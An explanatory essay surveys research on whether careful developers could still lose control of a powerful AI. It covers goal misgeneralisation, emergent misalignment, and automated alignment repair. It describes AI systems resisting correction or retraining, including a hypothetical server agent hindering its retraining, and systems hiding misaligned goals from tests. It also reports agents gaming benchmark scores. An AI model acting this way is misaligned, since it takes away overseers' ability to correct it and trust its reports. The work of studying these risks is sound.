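# Whether a powerful AI system could be hard to control even if its developers intend it to be safe

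## What it means to control an AI system, and the argument in outline

The control problem is the problem of keeping very capable AI systems under human direction. It has moved from research into regulation, and loss of control is now one of four systemic risks that developers must assess under the code of practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, if at all. Expert opinion on the likelihood of such scenarios varies greatly, they note. A narrower claim is that developers may sincerely want a safe system, work carefully towards one, and still end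 up with a system that does not reliably take direction.

People worried about losing control of machines before computers existed. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which argued that people were creating their own successors and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to repair and reproduce them, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told a Manchester audience in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, believes Turing meant machines that pursue badly chosen objectives, though the words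 he quotes do not say this. Turing himself referred to Butler's later novel *Erewhon*, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in it never take control. Neither Butler nor Turing explained how a machine would disobey makers who meant it to be obedient.

### Misuse, carelessness and loss of control

A powerful AI system can do harm because someone misuses it, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power station and it works exactly as directed. It can also do harm because its developer is careless and, for example, skips tests to meet a launch date. Even when nobody has bad intentions or cuts corners, it can do harm because the developer tries to keep it under control and fails. The claim that a system could be hard to control despite its developer's good intentions is about this last case. Limits on access help against misuse, and standards and inspections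 help against carelessness, but neither does much when a conscientious developer's best practice is not good enough.

Published lists of risks divide them differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. "Mistakes" here means mistakes by the AI system, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. A developer's carelessness has no category of its own and could contribute to several of the four. The category closest to the case of the careful developer is misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Bengio and colleagues, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, put loss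 of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. That label is a little misleading, because the systems that cause most concern would be pursuing the wrong goal very effectively.

Reducing one of these dangers can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a system is more useful to operators with bad aims if it faithfully does what they want. Solving the control problem would therefore not by itself make powerful AI safe.

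### Control, alignment, correction and resistance

People control an AI system when they can direct, correct or stop it, whatever it would otherwise do. So a system that happens to do what people want, but would keep doing it even if they changed their minds, is not under their control.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the literature rarely defines control before discussing its loss, and they propose a broader definition of control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their view, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry however good the harvest, and humanity could lose control of its affairs through AI disruption even if no AI system gained any control. That worry is reasonable, but whether a given system takes direction is a narrower question, and the narrower definition suits it better. They also observe that control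 comes in degrees and that one group may have it while another does not, which applies to both questions. For example, a developer can lose the ability to steer a system in some respects but still be able to shut it down.

Alignment is a match between what a system aims at and what its developers or users want it to aim at. A system can be aligned without being under control, or the reverse, as two driverless taxis show. Suppose the first aims at exactly what its passenger wants, a safe and quick trip to the station, but has no stop button and does not respond to speech. The trip goes well, but the taxi would have kept going even if the passenger had needed to get out, so it is aligned but not controlled. Now suppose that training has left the second taxi with a tendency to prefer long routes with higher fares, which neither the passenger nor the company wants. This taxi is not aligned, but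 the passenger still controls it because they can see the map, change the route and stop the car at any moment.

Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control, because a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. That is true if "perfectly" covers everything the developer wants, including the wish that the system accept correction even when it seems mistaken. A system can share the developer's aims for a task without sharing that wish. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety-engineering methods to AI, describes such a case, in which a system shares the intended objectives, understands them better than the person in charge, and does not carry out an order because compliance would create a hazard. The system may be right, but the person in charge has still lost the ability to overrule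 it. Uuk and colleagues also accept that safety measures might control an unaligned system, but note that researchers dispute whether such measures can ever suffice for a highly capable one.

Correction is any act by which people change, retrain, restrict or switch off a system. Resistance is behaviour that hinders correction because correction would frustrate what the system is pursuing. A taxi that drives on when told to stop is resisting if it does so because stopping would lose it the fare it is pursuing, but not if its microphone has failed or it misheard the instruction. A passenger might see no difference between these cases.

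*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by how far the system goes beyond a literal order, also using a car as the example. The passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under what Yampolskiy calls *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the first rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because its model of the passenger implies that they would benefit from a workout.

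Uuk and colleagues rename aligned control "intention-based control" to avoid confusion with alignment in general. As control moves from explicit to delegated, the car becomes less likely to do something foolish by following an order literally, but it depends more on its own model of the passenger, which can be wrong. If the passenger shouted because they smelled smoke, a car that heads for the rest stop is acting on the wrong intention, and it then matters whether the car obeys a second, sharper order. Delegated control is barely human control, and Yampolskiy describes it as the AI being in control. Uuk and colleagues therefore exclude both ends of the range and define loss of control as a failure between them, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

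### How developers make a present-day model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they have the network predict the next word in a text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the values slightly to make the actual next word more probable. They repeat this over an enormous body of text; Russell wrote in 2022 that language systems already processed, in a few days, thousands of times more text than any human has ever read. The network becomes good at continuing almost any kind of text, and in the process it learns a great deal about the subjects the text covers. It has no particular tendency to be helpful or honest, because the text it learned from contains every sort of speaker.

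The next stage is post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says is increasingly the source of improvements in ability. The model produces answers or carries out tasks, and the results are scored by people who compare two answers, another model that grades them, or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical values to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) names two usual methods for alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements as the reward, while direct preference optimisation adjusts the model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward. With either method, training shifts probabilities and puts no hard rules into the code, as *Against Coercion*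 (2026) stresses. A developer may write many pages about the character it wants a model to have, but those pages affect the model only through examples, instructions and scores. Because developers do not write the model's aims into its code, they cannot find out what those aims are by reading it.

This differs from much of the older literature. Russell describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it, so the danger is that they define it badly. Developers of a trained language model can still define the reward badly, but they also cannot be sure what the model has learned from it.

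### Four premises

The argument that a careful developer could lose control has four premises.

1. Training shapes a system's behaviour, and it may leave the system with aims that its developer did not intend.
2. A system with an unusual cognitive profile (a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across mental abilities unlike a human's) is hard to predict, test and supervise.
3. A system that has unintended aims, and enough foresight, has reason to resist correction.
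4. If the system is capable enough, its resistance succeeds.

The conclusion is that good intentions do not guarantee control. Saying that a system has an "aim" need not imply that it has feelings or conscious wishes. *Against Coercion* makes this point about self-preservation, which we can attribute to a system based on how it functions, without settling whether it fears anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume only that advanced systems pursue goals "in some sense", and note that there are strong incentives to build such systems.

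An invented case shows how the premises fit together. A company trains an agent to keep its servers running and rewards it for a low fault count on a dashboard. The engineers want working servers, but the agent learns to pursue a clean dashboard, which during training required the same behavior. The agent is very good at tracing obscure software faults but surprisingly poor at telling which faults matter to customers, so the engineers' tests, adapted from tests for human administrators, miss the difference. Customers complain, and the engineers prepare to retrain the agent. If the agent can predict that it will no longer keep the dashboard clean after retraining, its aim gives it a reason to hinder them. Whether it succeeds depends on its skill and on what the engineers have given it access to.

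The conclusion needs premises 1, 3 and 4. If premise 1 fails, the agent pursues what the engineers intended, and careful engineers intend it to accept correction. If premise 3 fails, the agent is faulty and the engineers repair it. If only premise 4 fails, the agent tries to hinder the repair but the engineers retrain it anyway, so they would be alarmed but still in control.

If premise 2 is true, developers are less likely to notice an unintended aim and fix it while that is still easy. If they could reliably infer a system's aims from its behaviour in tests, premise 1 might be true of every system they trained and little harm might result, because they would catch each case in time. Someone could reject premise 2 and still accept the conclusion, since developers overlook things in ordinary software too, but the danger would then look much smaller.

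People can also lose control of an AI system that does not resist them. Uuk and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, distinguish active from passive loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The four premises concern only active loss of control.

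### "Could", "will" and "impossible"

People arguing about AI risk often shift between three different claims: that a powerful system *could* be hard to control, that it *will* be, and that control is *impossible*.

Claiming that control is impossible requires a proof that no method would work, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Yampolskiy claims that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, though this depends heavily on what "fully" means. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that" and says he uses "impossible" in the second sense.

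The claim that control "will be hard" is a forecast, so it needs each premise to be likely for the systems that companies actually build. For illustration, if each of premises 1, 3 and 4 had a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all three together would be about 34%. Uuk and colleagues summarise a forecasting argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Its four premises are that AI capable of disempowering humanity is feasible by 2100, that someone will build it, that it will be misaligned because alignment is so difficult, and that it will then try to disempower humanity. Yampolskiy quotes an optimistic forecast by a writer named Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment with operators' goals, in a narrow sense, at roughly 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of others.

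Baumann's estimate of a one-in-five chance that alignment fails is compatible with the claim that a powerful AI system could be hard to control. That claim requires only that the premises could realistically all be true together. If it is right, developers' good intentions are not enough to ensure that a system will be controllable. The published evidence is about strong enough to support this claim. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence leans towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, above all artificial test settings, and they say that the rating is not a probability. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the rating does not account for the systems of 2026.

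## Why training can instil aims the developer did not intend

### Two failures of training

Premise 1 says that training may leave a system with aims its developer did not intend. This can happen because the reward measures the wrong thing, as when engineers who want working servers reward a clean dashboard and get an agent that pursues clean dashboards. It can also happen when the reward measures exactly the right thing, if a different aim would have earned just as much in the situations that came up during training and the system learns that aim instead. Improving the reward fixes only the first problem, because in the second the reward was already right.

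Even a small error in the reward can favour an aim the developer did not intend. Suppose a grader judges answers to 10,000 questions, and on 100 of them it rejects the correct answer and would accept a particular wrong one. A system that does the task as intended answers every question correctly, and the grader approves 9,900 of its answers. A system that aims at approval gives the same answers except on those 100 questions, where it gives the wrong answer the grader accepts, so the grader approves all 10,000. Training therefore favours the second system. If the developer then tests both systems with the same grader, the test cannot reveal the fault, and the faulty system scores higher.

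The example works only if the grader's mistakes are predictable. If they are random, no system can learn which 100 questions to answer wrongly. Even if they are predictable, training can favour the system that learns them without necessarily producing it. The two systems get the same reward on 99% of the questions, so if a system has already learned to do the task as intended, training pushes it only slightly away from doing so.

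Another grader would expose the fault if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Suppose it also misjudges 1% of answers. It would approve about 9,900 answers from the system that does the task as intended. It would approve about 9,802 from the approval-seeking system, because it would reject about 99 of the 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, about 99 of the 9,900 correct ones. But graders who follow the same instructions, or models that learned from similar text, may well make the same mistakes, and then the gap disappears. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives such errors as a reason why handing alignment research to AI agents could fail even if no agent sabotages it. Humans and agents could both miss a systematic error and become confident in a system that is not aligned.

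### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration that a correct reward is not enough to instil the intended aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a neural network to play CoinRun, an arcade game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the experimenters wanted. In the training levels, however, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

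Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. Their formal definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path through a test level. The first assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and is averaged over the candidate functions. The second assumes that the path comes from a mechanism that is not optimising anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent's test reward is low and the first probability is, on average, greater than the second. They computed these probabilities only in a small grid world, so the evidence for goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun is the agent's observed behaviour.

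Even in such a simple game, it took further experiments to work out what the agent had learned. The main result fitted "go right" and "go to the tall wall" equally well, and the further experiments favoured "go right". In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them always helped. When the experimenters made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, even though the extras were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

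The failure was fairly easy to fix in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a different learning method came to pursue the coin after it continued learning in the changed levels without reward information. All of these fixes relied on someone knowing that the coin's position mattered. Variety in general did not help. The standard agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 different levels and still misgeneralised. A developer who does not know which features of the training situations always occurred together cannot easily tell which ones to vary.

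### Emergent misalignment

Game-playing agents of this kind are tiny by present standards, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger sort of generalisation in large language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a chosen set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for help with Python code with an answer that had a security hole in it. The users in these examples never asked for insecure code and the answers never warned about it, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues explain in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

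The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about matters unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on that version, the model produced insecure code in more than 80% of cases and misaligned answers to unrelated questions in about 20%, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* gives a rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

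The experiment included two control datasets. One had the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the tests. The second control is more informative because it suggests that the insecure code alone does not cause the misalignment. The effect seems to depend on what writing such code unasked implies about the writer.

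Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use about fifty questions at most, and some fewer than ten. Another language model scores the answers, and any answer that scores below a fixed threshold counts as misaligned. Changing the questions, the judge or the threshold changes the rate, so the 20% figure should be treated with some caution. They built a benchmark (a standard scored test) with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and applied it to eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. It is therefore a stretch to say that fine-tuning gave GPT-4o an unintended *aim*. A model that gives four acceptable answers for every bad one has acquired a disposition that shows only some of the time, whereas the CoinRun agent pursued its goal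 steadily.

The experimenters also chose bad training data on purpose, which a careful developer would not do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports results somewhat closer to ordinary practice. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and found broad misalignment every time. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment.

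Emergent misalignment was weaker in the more realistic settings that Domingues and colleagues tested. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Data written by humans produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. However, Domingues and colleagues cite later work in which cheating during a developer's production training induced emergent misalignment, so the effect does not require deliberately bad data.

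#### Why it happens

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that narrow fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthens a malicious one. Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Strengthening a single pattern could raise an aligned model's misalignment rate to as high as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with these patterns, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

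This explanation fits the control experiments well, but Domingues and colleagues regard the cause as still contested. Other researchers emphasise the intent implied by the data, or properties of the training process. These accounts make competing predictions, but nobody has yet been able to test them against one another because each rests on its own mix of models and data.

It is also unclear how robust the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and concentrated in models with more than 200 billion adjustable values. If that pattern holds, it is not reassuring, because the most capable models tend to be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that the effect may partly reflect artefacts of datasets and evaluations. Its experiments did induce misalignment, but a small number of good examples at first seemed to erase it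 almost at once. After the experimenters normalised the data while preserving its meaning, models instead went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

#### Whether developers can cure it

Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so in most cases developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early, losing less than 10% of task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no run that fitted the data equally well and had much better broad alignment. The last two results are compatible because early stopping gives up a little of the narrow skill, whereas Zhang and colleagues were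 looking for a way to keep all of it.

Dubiński and colleagues give the strongest reason for caution. They tested three proposed cures for misalignment: mixing harmless data into the training set, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, then removing the instruction afterwards. The aim is to make the model less likely to learn the behaviour as a general trait. All three methods worked on the standard questions, but misalignment came back when the researchers added cues that resembled the training data.

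- After training on a mixture that was 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When an instruction told it to format its answers as Python strings, it gave them 22.3% of the time.
- After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, the rate with the same instruction was only 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.
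- They trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. With no instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never said that their name was Hitler. With the training instruction restored, they did so almost every time, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, sometimes set it off.

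They also re-examined the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data looked aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. The original control result therefore holds for ordinary questions, but less reliably for questions framed like the training data.

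Some of these rates are very low, and the cures usually reduced misalignment even when the cue was present. Inoculation prompting also left less misalignment when the model trained on its own answers. With the training instruction restored, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's answers. Researchers are also beginning to predict which cues will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of it when the prompt puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation instruction produces. Still, a developer who ran only the standard tests would have passed many of these models.

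### Can any finite test show what a system aims at?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a Scientific American opinion article summarising his journal paper, that this kind of problem can never be solved and that aligning language models is "a fool's errand". People can put a language model into endlessly many situations, and it could have learned any of endlessly many functions. Researchers can test it in only a few of those situations, and never in the ones that matter most, such as having real power over humanity. Arvan compares a model that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lies. Every observation before that moment fits both. He concludes that no research, whether it tests behaviour or studies a model's internal workings, can tell them apart until it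 is too late.

That midnight has passed, but anyone can rewrite the example with a later date, so its passing settles nothing.

The logical point is correct, but it applies to any conclusion drawn from finite evidence. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue", which describes things that are examined before some future date and are green, and things that are not examined by then and are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the next ones to be blue. Likewise, every load test on a bridge fits both the hypothesis that the bridge is sound and the hypothesis that it is sound only until some future date. If underdetermination made AI alignment impossible, it would make engineering impossible too. It would also undermine Arvan's own proposal to manage AI systems as we manage people, with police, military and social practices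 that deter bad behaviour, because the evidence that deterrence will keep working is also finite.

The number of bad hypotheses also doesn't make any of them likely. For example, someone could reasonably be 99.9% confident that a bridge is sound and divide the remaining 0.1% among infinitely many dates on which it might collapse.

The argument applies to AI in particular only if something about how people make or test AI systems makes their aims more likely to differ from the intended ones precisely where the tests do not reach. Nobody knows of a process that would make a bridge collapse on a set date, but there are some candidates for a comparable process in AI. Training with a grader that makes predictable mistakes favours an aim that the grader cannot detect. Training situations can also differ systematically from the situations of use, as in CoinRun, and then good behaviour in training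 is little evidence of good behaviour in use. Dubiński and colleagues' models did behave well on standard questions and badly elsewhere, though the experimenters had set this up.

Arvan offers a different candidate explanation, which is that language models can tell when someone is testing them and that a system with misaligned goals does best by hiding them. If so, the system's behaviour in tests is poor evidence of its goals, because the system is reacting to the test. But a system has a reason to hide its goals only if they are already misaligned, so this explains how an unintended aim could survive testing but gives no reason to expect one in the first place. Arvan makes the point conditionally, saying that if models were misaligned, we would probably find out too late.

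Even with the extra premise, it does not follow that misalignment would be discovered too late. Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden misalignment before it hurt anyone, by using what they knew about the training data to choose their test questions. Arvan is right if he means that tests cannot *prove* a system is aligned. His argument supports the claim that a system could have an unintended aim despite passing its tests, but it falls well short of showing that alignment is impossible.

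### Automated repair of known failures

There is also evidence that developers can correct much of what goes wrong in training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's beliefs), power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and compared scores on three to five public benchmarks.

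The agents succeeded on all ten. For every failure, the best method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and it carried over to larger models, in one case 4.7 times larger. The methods improved almost all results in multi-turn conversations that another AI system designed to provoke the bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts.

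The ten-out-of-ten result covers a selected set of alignment failures. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely, that a deployed model might plausibly show, and that had benchmarks which passed a validation check. Among open models with 2 to 7 billion adjustable values, they picked the one with the most room to improve on each failure. They excluded pairings in which the model scored above 90% or below 5%, since a score below 5% might reflect missing ability. These choices are sensible for a study of whether agents can do this kind of work, but they mean that every failure was one that people had already recognised, could measure, and had reason to think training could change.

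All ten reported methods also reduced the ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check for lost ability because, with samples of that size, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the reported methods was flagged, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

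In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours building training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This is evidence that unintended behaviour is not always hard to correct.

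The study mainly narrows premise 1. If developers know which behaviour they are looking for and can score it reliably, they can probably reduce it with fairly few resources. The study does not cover failures that nobody has yet described or that are too rare to appear in a benchmark, because the agents would have no score to improve. It also does not cover research whose results are hard for people to judge, where *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that errors will go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they describe all their evaluations as proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

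## Abilities distributed unlike a human's

### Cognitive profiles

According to Premise 2, a system with an unusual cognitive profile, or pattern of mental strengths and weaknesses, is hard to predict, test and supervise. People's profiles differ too, and an accountant may be quick with figures and hopeless at reading maps. But human profiles vary only within limits, and we rely on those limits, mostly without noticing, whenever we judge what somebody else can do.

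People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities. It has three levels, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is one underlying thing or a by-product of many overlapping processes, but some reasons for the correlations are fairly clear. Human brains all follow much the same plan, illness and schooling affect many abilities at once, and most hard tasks draw on the same few basic abilities, such as holding several things in mind.

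Human abilities correlate, so skill at one task is evidence of skill at another. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on one (better than about 98% of the population) will on average score one standard deviation above average on the other (better than about 84%). If the correlation were zero, the first score would not help predict the second. The inference is even safer for basic abilities, because nearly every healthy adult has them. An employer who hires a mathematician, for example, does not check whether she can remember the next day what a colleague told her.

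These correlations hold among humans but may not hold for AI systems. A language model gets its abilities from its training data, and its parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. It can therefore have extensive mathematical knowledge and still retain nothing from an earlier conversation, unless other software stores that conversation and feeds it back in.

### Measuring a model's profile

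*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores two of OpenAI's models out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten domains of human ability. It takes the domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, leaving out physical abilities and senses such as smell and touch, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people.

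| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile no healthy person has. The scores for individual domains are more informative than the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the domains lets exceptional performance in one hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if it had no long-term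 memory storage.

The scale also has a ceiling, so a system that knew more mathematics than any human would get the same 10 points as one that had only mastered the tested material. The table therefore shows where a model falls short of a well-educated adult but not how far it exceeds one, which matters at least as much for judging control. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks for people to assess by hand, and they expect that different graders could reach different totals. GPT-5 is now an old model, and although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still uses the 2025 scores, newer systems may have quite different gaps.

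The abilities of AI systems are also correlated with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that a variety of abilities improve together as more computing is used in pretraining. This is a good reason to expect a larger model to beat a smaller one at most things, but it doesn't imply that a model that beats most people at one thing will match them at another.

Google DeepMind has proposed a more thorough way to measure ability profiles. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties, including metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would give a system tasks it has never seen, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty. So far this is only a plan. The profiles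 they present are of invented systems, and they say good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also think AI systems are likely to have cognitive processes that humans lack, and a list of faculties drawn from human psychology would omit these.

### From a strange profile to weak control

#### Failures in unexpected places

People put safeguards where they expect trouble, so if they cannot predict where a system will fail, they will guard the wrong places. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give unusually clear evidence of how accurately informed people can predict such failures. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use,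 additional computing hardware and full web access to produce its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The only technical fault that people had to fix for them was a bug in the software connecting the model to its tools. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

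The original authors still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods but stopped exploring after five hours. Reviews by other AI systems listed many of the faults human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

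A person who could do that engineering could almost certainly keep to a page limit, so the usual inference from one skill to another failed. The collaborators misjudged one large part of the agents' profile, but they got another about right and did not do badly overall. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts, and their median estimate of the chance of even a weak acceptance was 30%, mostly because they doubted the agents' creativity and judgement. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, although a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

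The collaborators' main mistake in this study was to underestimate the agents. Nobody lost control of anything, but a developer who made the same mistake might give an agent generous access to its machines, assuming the agent could not do much with them.

#### Abilities that human tests miss

Tests designed for people make it easy to underestimate an AI system's abilities. They often check for the ability a person would need to do a task, but a machine may do the task some other way.

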